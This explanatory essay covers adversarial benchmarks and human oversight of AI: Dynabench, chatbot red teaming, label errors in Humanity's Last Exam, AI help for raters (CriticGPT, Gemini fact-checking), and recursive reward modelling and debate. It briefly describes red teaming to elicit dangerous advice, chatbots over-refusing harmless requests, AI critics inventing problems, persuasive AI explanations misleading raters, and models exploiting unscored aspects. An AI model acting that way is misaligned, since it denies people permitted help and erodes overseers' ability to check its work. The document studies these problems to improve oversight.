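In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) let researchers set up their own tasks on the platform, using software described in *Dynatask* (2022). The following year, Facebook's parent company, Meta, handed Dynabench to MLCommons, a consortium best known for its tests of AI hardware. MLCommons reported at the time that the platform had over 1,800 registered users, who had contributed more than 500,000 examples. That total probably includes many examples that did not fool a model, since the figures for the first four tasks include such examples.

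MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still presents Dynabench as the platform behind one of its working groups. The group plans to add new tasks, including a major one on safety, and features for experiments with large language models. It also wants to find sustainable funding, so the platform's future is apparently not secure. The page is undated, so it is weak evidence of how much people use Dynabench in 2026.

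At the launch, Meta AI wrote that the process "cannot saturate", because people can always start a new round against a better model. But a new round is useful only while people can still find mistakes and other people can recognise them. By the third round of Adversarial NLI, fewer than one attempt in ten led to a confirmed error, and Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to become essential soon. A few years later, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam asked experts in many fields for questions that leading models could not answer.

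### Red teaming of chatbots

Companies that make chatbots use a related method called red teaming, in which people look for ways to make a chatbot behave badly, such as by giving dangerous advice. The companies then try to fix the weaknesses, often before release. Nie and colleagues had already compared their writers to "white hat" hackers, who look for security holes so that the owner can close them. In both methods, people search for failures, developers retrain the model on those failures, and people try again.

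The objection about examples tied to one model matters less in red teaming, because a company wants to find the weaknesses of its own chatbot. It matters again when someone uses successful attempts against one chatbot to compare several. The chatbot originally attacked will look worse than it should, unless its developers have already trained it on those attempts, in which case it may look better than it should.

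Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that retraining a chatbot mainly on attempts to trick it could worsen its performance in ordinary conversations. It might, for example, start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Developers could reduce this risk by mixing in plenty of ordinary conversations and testing on them as well. The results are only indirect evidence about chatbots, though, because Kaushik and colleagues studied short factual answers.

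Checking whether the model failed is harder in red teaming than in Dynabench. Dynabench's tasks have a short list of possible labels, or an answer in the passage, so people can easily tell whether the model's answer matches the writer's. A chatbot can give any answer, so somebody has to decide whether it is bad enough to count as a failure. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking annotators whether an answer is good enough, but add that tasks like this need more research. At a minimum, someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answer. Even on Adversarial NLI, where the labels were much clearer, checkers rejected about half of the writers' apparent successes in the later rounds.

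Neither method can show that a model has no weaknesses left. If 300 attempts to fool a model all fail, as many as 1% of similar attempts could still succeed, by the same calculation that lawyers use when they sample discarded documents. At that rate, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could be fooled a great many times. The testers also can't estimate the rate for kinds of attempt they didn't think of.

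## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built it in 2024 and 2025. Leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The organisers wanted questions that models could not answer, so they tried every question on models first. Unlike Dynabench's researchers, they did not require other people to confirm every answer.

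### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, describe the process:

1. An expert writes a question with a short, definite answer and explains how to reach it.
2. Several leading models try to answer. They included GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google.
3. The question goes forward if every model fails. On multiple-choice questions, one model may succeed, because it may have guessed.
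4. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees score the question and suggest improvements.
5. The organisers and a group of reviewers choose the final questions from the best-rated ones.

Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors of the paper. They made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Those questions went to reviewers.

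The reviewers' main job was to decide whether a question followed the guidelines. They did not have to check its solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A question that every leading model gets wrong will often take an expert longer than that, so in many cases the person who wrote it may have been the only one who had worked out the answer.

### Why the filter concentrates wrong answers

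As with the questions written to fool BERT, a question can pass the filter because either the model or the question's author got the answer wrong. The filter removes sound questions that are easy for the models, but keeps most questions whose official answer is wrong, even easy ones.

Here is an invented example. Experts submit 1,000 questions, and 5% of their answers are wrong. The models match 80% of the right answers but only 2% of the wrong ones:

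| | Submitted | Models match the answer | Survive the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong answer | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 761 | 239 |

Now 49 of the 239 questions, or about 20%, have wrong answers. To get back to 5%, reviewers would have to reject 39 of those 49 without rejecting any sound questions.

In general, if a share *w* of the submitted answers are wrong, and the models match a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, then:

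share of wrong answers after filtering = w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

As models improve, *a* rises and the sound questions disappear, while most of the wrong answers stay. With the same 5% of wrong answers at the start:

| Right answers the models match | Questions that survive | Share with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 524 | 9% |
| 80% | 239 | 21% |
| 95% | about 97 | 51% |
| 99% | about 59 | 84% |

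So as the filtering model improves, labelling errors make up a larger share of the surviving questions. Adding more models has the same effect if all of them have to fail, because the filter drops a sound question as soon as one model solves it. The filter does remove a mislabelled question when the models make the same mistake as its author, because their answers then match the wrong label.

The models failed on about 19% of the real attempts, close to the 24% in the example. If 5% of the attempts came with wrong answers and the models failed on nearly all of those, they would have made up about a quarter of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. But nobody knows what share of the attempts actually came with wrong answers, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

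The process also gave question writers little reason to doubt their work. Although they found out at once when a question was too easy and could rewrite it, a writer who had made a mistake saw every model "fail" and moved a step closer to a prize.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to how the organisers selected questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also mentions the short time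 reviewers spent on each question, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

The organisers had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every answer that at least one expert disputed. Phan and colleagues estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

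They gave three reasons why an outside audit might overcount errors. A single reviewer can miss proof that an answer is right, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions draw on hands-on research experience that was never published. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while a reviewer may look for proof that the option is correct.

All three are reasonable, and the move from 25% to 18% suggests that the first one matters. But the second also makes the exam harder to trust, because other people can't easily confirm an answer that rests on one person's laboratory experience. Even 18% is a lot for gold labels. After this dispute, the organisers launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report problems, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

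### HLE-Verified

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released a larger audit in February 2026. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in two stages.

In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each question was clear and complete, whether the answer was correct, and whether the author's explanation was valid. Several models also tried each question eight times. The team's experts then reviewed both sets of results and passed a question only if they had positive grounds to believe the question and answer were sound. They passed 668 questions, or 27%.

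About half of the other 73% of questions, which failed to pass, still had valid answers, and some had a good answer with a faulty explanation. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the team's experts picked or combined the best ones. They corrected 1,143 questions this way and listed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Many of the uncertain questions were in engineering and the humanities, partly because the second stage covered only mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science.

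Some of the errors were plain. One question described complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and its official answer put the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. A mathematical formula failed on small cases that the team worked out by hand.

Another correction is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a second model speeds up a language model by drafting words that the first accepts or rejects. The question was what share of drafts the first model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. The question writer's answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. But an engineer running the test might well see slightly less than 100%, so the original answer could reflect the practical knowledge that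 the organisers wanted to capture.

The audits used different standards, so their error rates are hard to compare:

| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts the answer | about 30% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after several reviews | 18% |
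| Phan and colleagues | Whole public exam | Experts disagree after several reviews | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam, text only | Auditors changed the question or answer | about 26% |

The last figure comes from the scores in the next table. Correcting the faulty questions raised scores on them almost four times as much as on the whole exam, so they must make up roughly a quarter of it. The figure includes questions where the team fixed only notation or wording, which helps explain why it is higher than 15.4%.

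### The corrected questions were easier than the rest

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original exam and the revised one, using text-only questions. Here are five of the models. The last two columns cover only the questions where the team had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Faulty questions, original | Same questions, corrected |
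|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average over the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the faulty questions mattered little to anyone who used the exam only to rank models.

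The corrected questions were also easier than the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, compared with 29% of the whole revised exam, and every other model in the comparison also did better on the corrected questions, though for Gemini the difference was tiny. This is what the selection effect predicts, since an easy question could survive the filter only if its original answer was wrong.

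There are two other possible explanations. Experts can repair a question only if they can solve it, so the questions they repaired may already have been easier. The experts who settled the corrections could also see what models had answered. If this anchored them, some of the new answers may be biased towards the models' choices, as the Penn Treebank's labels were biased towards its tagger's. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as a hint, not as proof, but they did not have anyone correct a sample of questions without seeing those answers. Comparing the error rates of the accepted questions and the ones removed because models had solved them would test the selection effect more directly, but none of the audits covered the removed questions.

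Faulty questions also made the models look overconfident. A model that confidently gives the right answer to an easy question looks badly overconfident if the official answer is wrong. The exam's page at Scale Labs describes overconfidence as systematic. After the team corrected the faulty questions, a standard measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy on them fell from 63 to 28.

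### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam came out. By May 2026, the top score on Scale AI's own leaderboard was 46%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 55.5%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Models that can search the web and run code do better. In October, LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 70.0%.

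Those scores are closer to the maximum than they look. If between 15% and 26% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score between 74% and 85%, apart from a few lucky matches. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the official answers. It would most likely do that by having seen those answers, which are public. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with web access, it blocked pages known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a page, according to a set of notes also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to guard against this.

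Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam among its older tests (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Its main index uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that set in November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second.

### What a disagreement with the official answer now means

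The filter kept the questions where a model disagreed with the official answer, so its formula also gives the chance that the official answer is wrong when a model disagrees with it. In early 2025, the model was usually the one that was wrong. o1 scored 8%, so it disagreed with 92% of the official answers, and errors in those answers can explain at most 17–28% of the disagreements. For Claude Fable 5, which disagreed with 44.5%, the same error rates give 35–58%. So when one of the best models of 2026 disagrees with an official answer, the model and the answer are about equally likely to be wrong.

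On easier tests, a disputed gold label is now much more likely to be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed gold labels, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

Building another exam this way would therefore be a mistake in any subject where models are already very good. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If a model matched 98% of the right answers in the invented example, 72% of the surviving questions would have wrong answers. The organisers would need experts to solve every surviving question without seeing the author's answer or the model's.

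Disagreement is now more useful for finding labels to recheck, because a team can send its experts a short list of questions instead of the whole collection. But models may share an author's misconception or have memorised a wrong published answer, so the experts also have to check a random sample of the questions where everyone agrees, just as lawyers sample discarded documents.

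## AI help for people who judge chatbot answers

Humanity's Last Exam had official answers, even if some were wrong, but the people who rate chatbot answers for training usually have no answer key. Training can therefore reward mistakes that the raters overlook.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both tested whether another model can help raters notice more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for reducing the risks of very capable AI, includes such help among its methods. It also warns that raters who get a "spoon-fed" answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove much of the reason for having human raters.

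### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI's first large test used summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques by imitating human-written ones. In one example, a summary described a story about a king as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

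In the experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy into their own list with a click and then edit. This is pre-labelling, except that the model suggests flaws instead of labels.

People who had a model's help listed about 50% more flaws than people without it, and took only slightly longer. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

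AI help could make people's lists of flaws longer without making them better, because people might copy critiques that are wrong. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other people found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers also judged whether each criticism of their summary was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from people without help and 71% from people with help.

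Because their lists were longer, people with help also made more invalid criticisms. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Help also lowered people's average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. Without gold ratings, we can't tell which average is more accurate. A critic that looks only for flaws will tend to lower ratings whether or not they were too high. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task in which people compared answers, which is closer to what training a reward model requires, but found it harder to work with. Their results show that people find more flaws with help, but don't show whether they choose better answers.

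### Planting bugs to train a critic

Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on faulty lines of code. They trained it like this:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.
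3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the code, including their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that scored well.

The second step is adversarial data collection, as on Dynabench. On Dynabench, other people had to confirm that the model was wrong, but these contractors had planted the bug themselves, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. When the team used code without planted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse in automated tests.

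For comparison, the team had contractors write their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and faced some very difficult bugs.

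CriticGPT had an advantage in this test because it had trained on bugs planted in the same way. But ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more bugs than the contractors did, so this training doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Bugs caught and problems invented

A critique with ten comments is more likely to mention the real bug than one with two, but it is also more likely to contain an invented problem. The team could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. For each piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest score:

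score = reward model's score + *b* × number of comments

Here *b* is a bonus for each comment. Suppose the reward model gives 3.0 to a critique with two comments and 2.4 to one with five. If *b* is 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9. If *b* is 0.3, the long one does, 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a chatbot, because finding out would have meant collecting all the ratings again for each setting.

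People can also improve the balance between real bugs caught and invented ones. Some contractors started their critiques with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They mainly filtered these comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often added their own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Compared with contractors who had no help, they wrote more complete critiques but included more invented problems and trivial complaints.

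OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred those written by people using CriticGPT over those written by people working alone more than 60% of the time. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that a model had invented.

The team also used a critic to recheck finished labels. The critic checked ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who had no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

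This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people notice. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which may have been worse than average, and some reviewers may have accepted problems the critic had invented. A fairer test would have had other people rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. But the result suggests that a critic can find labels worth rechecking, which is how OpenAI's earlier team used the models behind its content filter.

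### From CriticGPT to a production code reviewer

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it wrote that it was starting to integrate similar models into its process for collecting ratings. In December 2025, a team that included one of CriticGPT's lead developers wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it had been designed for simpler tasks (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025).

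OpenAI's AI code reviewer comments on code changes that programmers or AI agents propose. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run code. It checks every proposed change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

The team chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They weigh the value of a comment like this:

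value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

*p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the time a correct comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check the comment, and *F* is the extra time lost to a false alarm. Suppose checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching a bug would save an hour, a comment about it is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only ten minutes, the comment needs more than a 75% chance.

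For training models to write code, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance. The separate automated checks they use there should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. So OpenAI uses AI checking heavily in both places, but the post does not describe raters of chatbot answers working with critiques, which was the plan in the 2024 announcement.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, though programmers may sometimes change code that was fine. The figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues tested that with bugs people had already confirmed, so the test could not cover bugs everyone had overlooked. They also warn that programmers could start to treat a review with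 no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested a different kind of help, for judging whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper gives a made-up but typical example, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about green lakes. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence for accuracy, and the majority decided the gold label.

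The researchers also trained a version of Gemini to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotes as evidence, explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

To measure the model's confidence, they ran it 50 times on every sentence. A program discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these became the AI's verdict, and its confidence was the share of outputs that agreed:

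confidence = outputs with the most common verdict / all outputs in the right format

The researchers set the confidence threshold at 62%. If 30 of 33 outputs label a sentence accurate, confidence is 91% and the AI's verdict stands. If only 20 do, confidence is 61% and people judge the sentence instead. This score measures how consistent the model is, so a model that makes the same mistake in every output will score 100%.

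The raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. These are the results for the whole collection:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least confident sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

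(The paper's appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the majority of raters.)

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The AI was right on 60.5% of those and the majority of raters on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. This took roughly 1,500 ratings, so at 25 ratings an hour, each extra correct label required about two hours of human work.

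Routing can't correct the errors the AI makes confidently, because people see only the sentences the AI is unsure about. By these figures, the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and it was confident about roughly 125 of those. Even if people had judged their 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have been about 93.5%. The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, since the researchers acknowledge that they chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

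Jain and colleagues use the same confidence routing that Amazon sold for labelling photographs. They describe their method as a practical version of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is reliable enough, and learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to hand to a person. They cite papers on both ideas from between 2017 and 2020, and note that the method also resembles active learning.

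Their main addition concerns the step after routing. The AI was wrong on nearly 40% of the sentences that people received, so its verdicts were poor advice, but its searches might still have found something useful.

### Evidence, verdicts and debate

The researchers compared nine ways of showing the AI's work with no help at all. Each group had different raters, about 72 on average. Here is how seven of the displays changed raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with no help:

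| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better | Worse |
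| "Debate" between two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

"Worse" in the last column means that raters relied too much on the AI. Without help, raters were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and about 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy when the AI was right rose to 86%. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, so their accuracy when the AI was wrong must have fallen to about 45%. Raters found the explanations persuasive whether or not the explanations were correct.

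Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79% of the time when the AI was right and 64% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for people without help. This was the only display that improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

Chance may explain part of that result, because the researchers tried nine displays. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would differ this much from no help would still be almost one in five. But Jain and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which showing people retrieved text also avoided over-reliance.

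Showing evidence without a verdict differs from pre-labelling because there is no suggested label to accept. The rater still has to read the quotes and decide, which takes time. All nine displays slowed people down, and search results alone took the longest, probably because raters had to find the relevant parts themselves.

In the debate display, raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was the lowest of any group at 64.9%, though not significantly worse than with no help. They may have ignored the arguments, since this display had twice as much text as the next longest. It was also a weak version of debate, because neither side could reply to the other and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both answers.

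Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The incentive was much larger than in the emissions experiment, and many more people could earn it, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

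### When raters gain practice

For the last wave of the study, the researchers invited the same pool of people back. Many had done a lot of fact-checking by then, including for other teams. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The improvement may come from practice, but less accurate raters may also have been more likely to drop out.

On the 280 sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, and seeing search results and quotes no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, a significant drop.

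A simple calculation shows why a verdict can harm better raters more. Suppose a rater copies the AI's verdict on a random share *s* of the sentences and judges the rest alone:

accuracy = (1 − *s*) × rater's own accuracy + *s* × AI's accuracy

The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. A rater who would score 67.3% alone loses 0.7 points by copying one in ten of its verdicts at random, and a rater who would score 74.1% loses about 1.4. Copying 30% of the verdicts would explain the whole fall from 74.1% to 70.0%. Real raters don't copy at random, and the evidence they see should help them a little, but better raters have less to gain from a less accurate AI.

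Practice may also have inflated the study's best result, 91.3%, a possibility Jain and colleagues mention themselves. They collected the ratings for it in a separate round, after the comparison of displays, and anyone from the earlier experiments could take part. They then compared it with the 89.3% from the first wave, when most people were new to the task. Individual raters in the later round were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences with evidence, hardly better than the 74.1% for unaided raters in the last wave.

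The last wave gives a fairer comparison because the groups worked at the same time. The AI alone scored 87.7%. Routing the 280 sentences to unaided raters raised overall accuracy to 90.3%, and routing them to raters with evidence raised it to 90.5%, so most of the extra gain from evidence had disappeared. When raters saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, overall accuracy was 88.9%.

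A company that employs the same raters for months could adopt a display that helps newcomers in a test but later does nothing or makes the raters less accurate. To find out, it would have to keep some raters unaided and compare the two groups from time to time.

### The same methods on other tasks

Two follow-up projects, both with Jain as a senior researcher, tried routing and assistance on a wider range of tasks and got much weaker results.

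*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the best routing method raised this to 69.3%, a difference far too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

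There was less to gain from routing, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Routing also missed most of those. On tasks that involved spotting deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. People tended to settle on the first answer, even when the second was correct.

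People had more to offer in the newer and larger project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority vote of unaided raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different items, so perfectly routing each item to either the AI or the people would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters, even the best routing method for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the AI alone or the people alone, whichever was more accurate.

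Assistance made raters less useful as a check on the AI. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all items on which people could have corrected Sonnet therefore dropped from 12.7% to about 7%. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect.

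The comparison was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is the same as with verdicts in the fact-checking study, and a team that looked only at raters' overall accuracy would have missed it. Neither follow-up tested giving raters evidence without suggested answers, which Shi and colleagues still consider promising.

### Scoring the help

To score these methods, the researchers needed to know the right answers, so OpenAI's team planted bugs or used ones an earlier rater had found. The planted bugs differed from the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, and the natural ones were easier to spot, since a person had already found them. Neither set included bugs that contractors would not notice or think to plant.

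Jain and colleagues judged single sentences instead of whole answers because good gold labels were easier to collect for them. Nearly every result in their study depends on those labels. Without them, the researchers could not have chosen the threshold or found that people beat the AI on the 280 sentences. They also could not have detected over-reliance, because it shows up only on items the AI is known to have got wrong.

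They expect such research to become harder as AI improves, because experts will be less able to supply gold labels. A team could still test a display on easier questions and then use it on harder ones, but it has little reason to assume that the benefit will carry over. The benefit of showing evidence did not last from one wave of raters to the next, even on the same 280 sentences.

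## What recursive reward modelling and debate ask for beyond labelling practice

In all of these tests of AI help for raters, researchers could find out who was right. Recursive reward modelling and debate, both proposed in 2018, are meant for work where nobody can easily find that out.

### Recursive reward modelling

A reward model learns from people's judgments, so it is only useful if people can tell good work from bad. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list cases where they can't. Machine code is too technical for most people, a corporate computer network is too complex, and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem may appear only years later. Their solution is to train helpers on easier tasks first:

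1. People judge a simple model's work without help, and developers train the model on their judgments.
2. That model helps people judge the work of a more capable model, and developers train the second model on those judgments.
3. The second model helps people judge a third, and so on.

One example of recursive reward modelling is training a model to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to score it takes too long, so people first train assistants to do smaller jobs, such as summarising the plot, describing how the characters develop and checking the grammar. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can judge whether an assistant does them well. A person then uses the assistants' reports to score the novel, and these scores train the model that writes novels.

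Suppose a character dies in chapter 12 and reappears without explanation in chapter 30. A good plot summary would mention both events, and the person evaluating the novel would lower its score. If the summary leaves out the death, the novel gets a good score and the writing model learns that such mistakes don't matter. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors in one model lead to larger ones in the next. They also warn that people must assess every aspect that matters, because a model can do anything with an aspect that nobody scores.

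The plan assumes that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may mean solving the whole problem. They expect the assumption to hold if the model must also explain its answer.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

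"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every advantage of both places, because each model picks the objection it considers strongest and the debate follows that one line of argument.

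Counting prime numbers shows why an honest debater should win. Suppose one debater claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask for separate counts for the numbers below and above 500,000. If the two counts add up to 80,000, at least one must be wrong. The opponent points out a wrong one, and the first debater has to split that range in half again. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge has only had to add the counts and test whether that number is prime.

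A judge who can do only quick calculations can directly check solutions to problems in the class NP. In theory, a debate between perfect debaters lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

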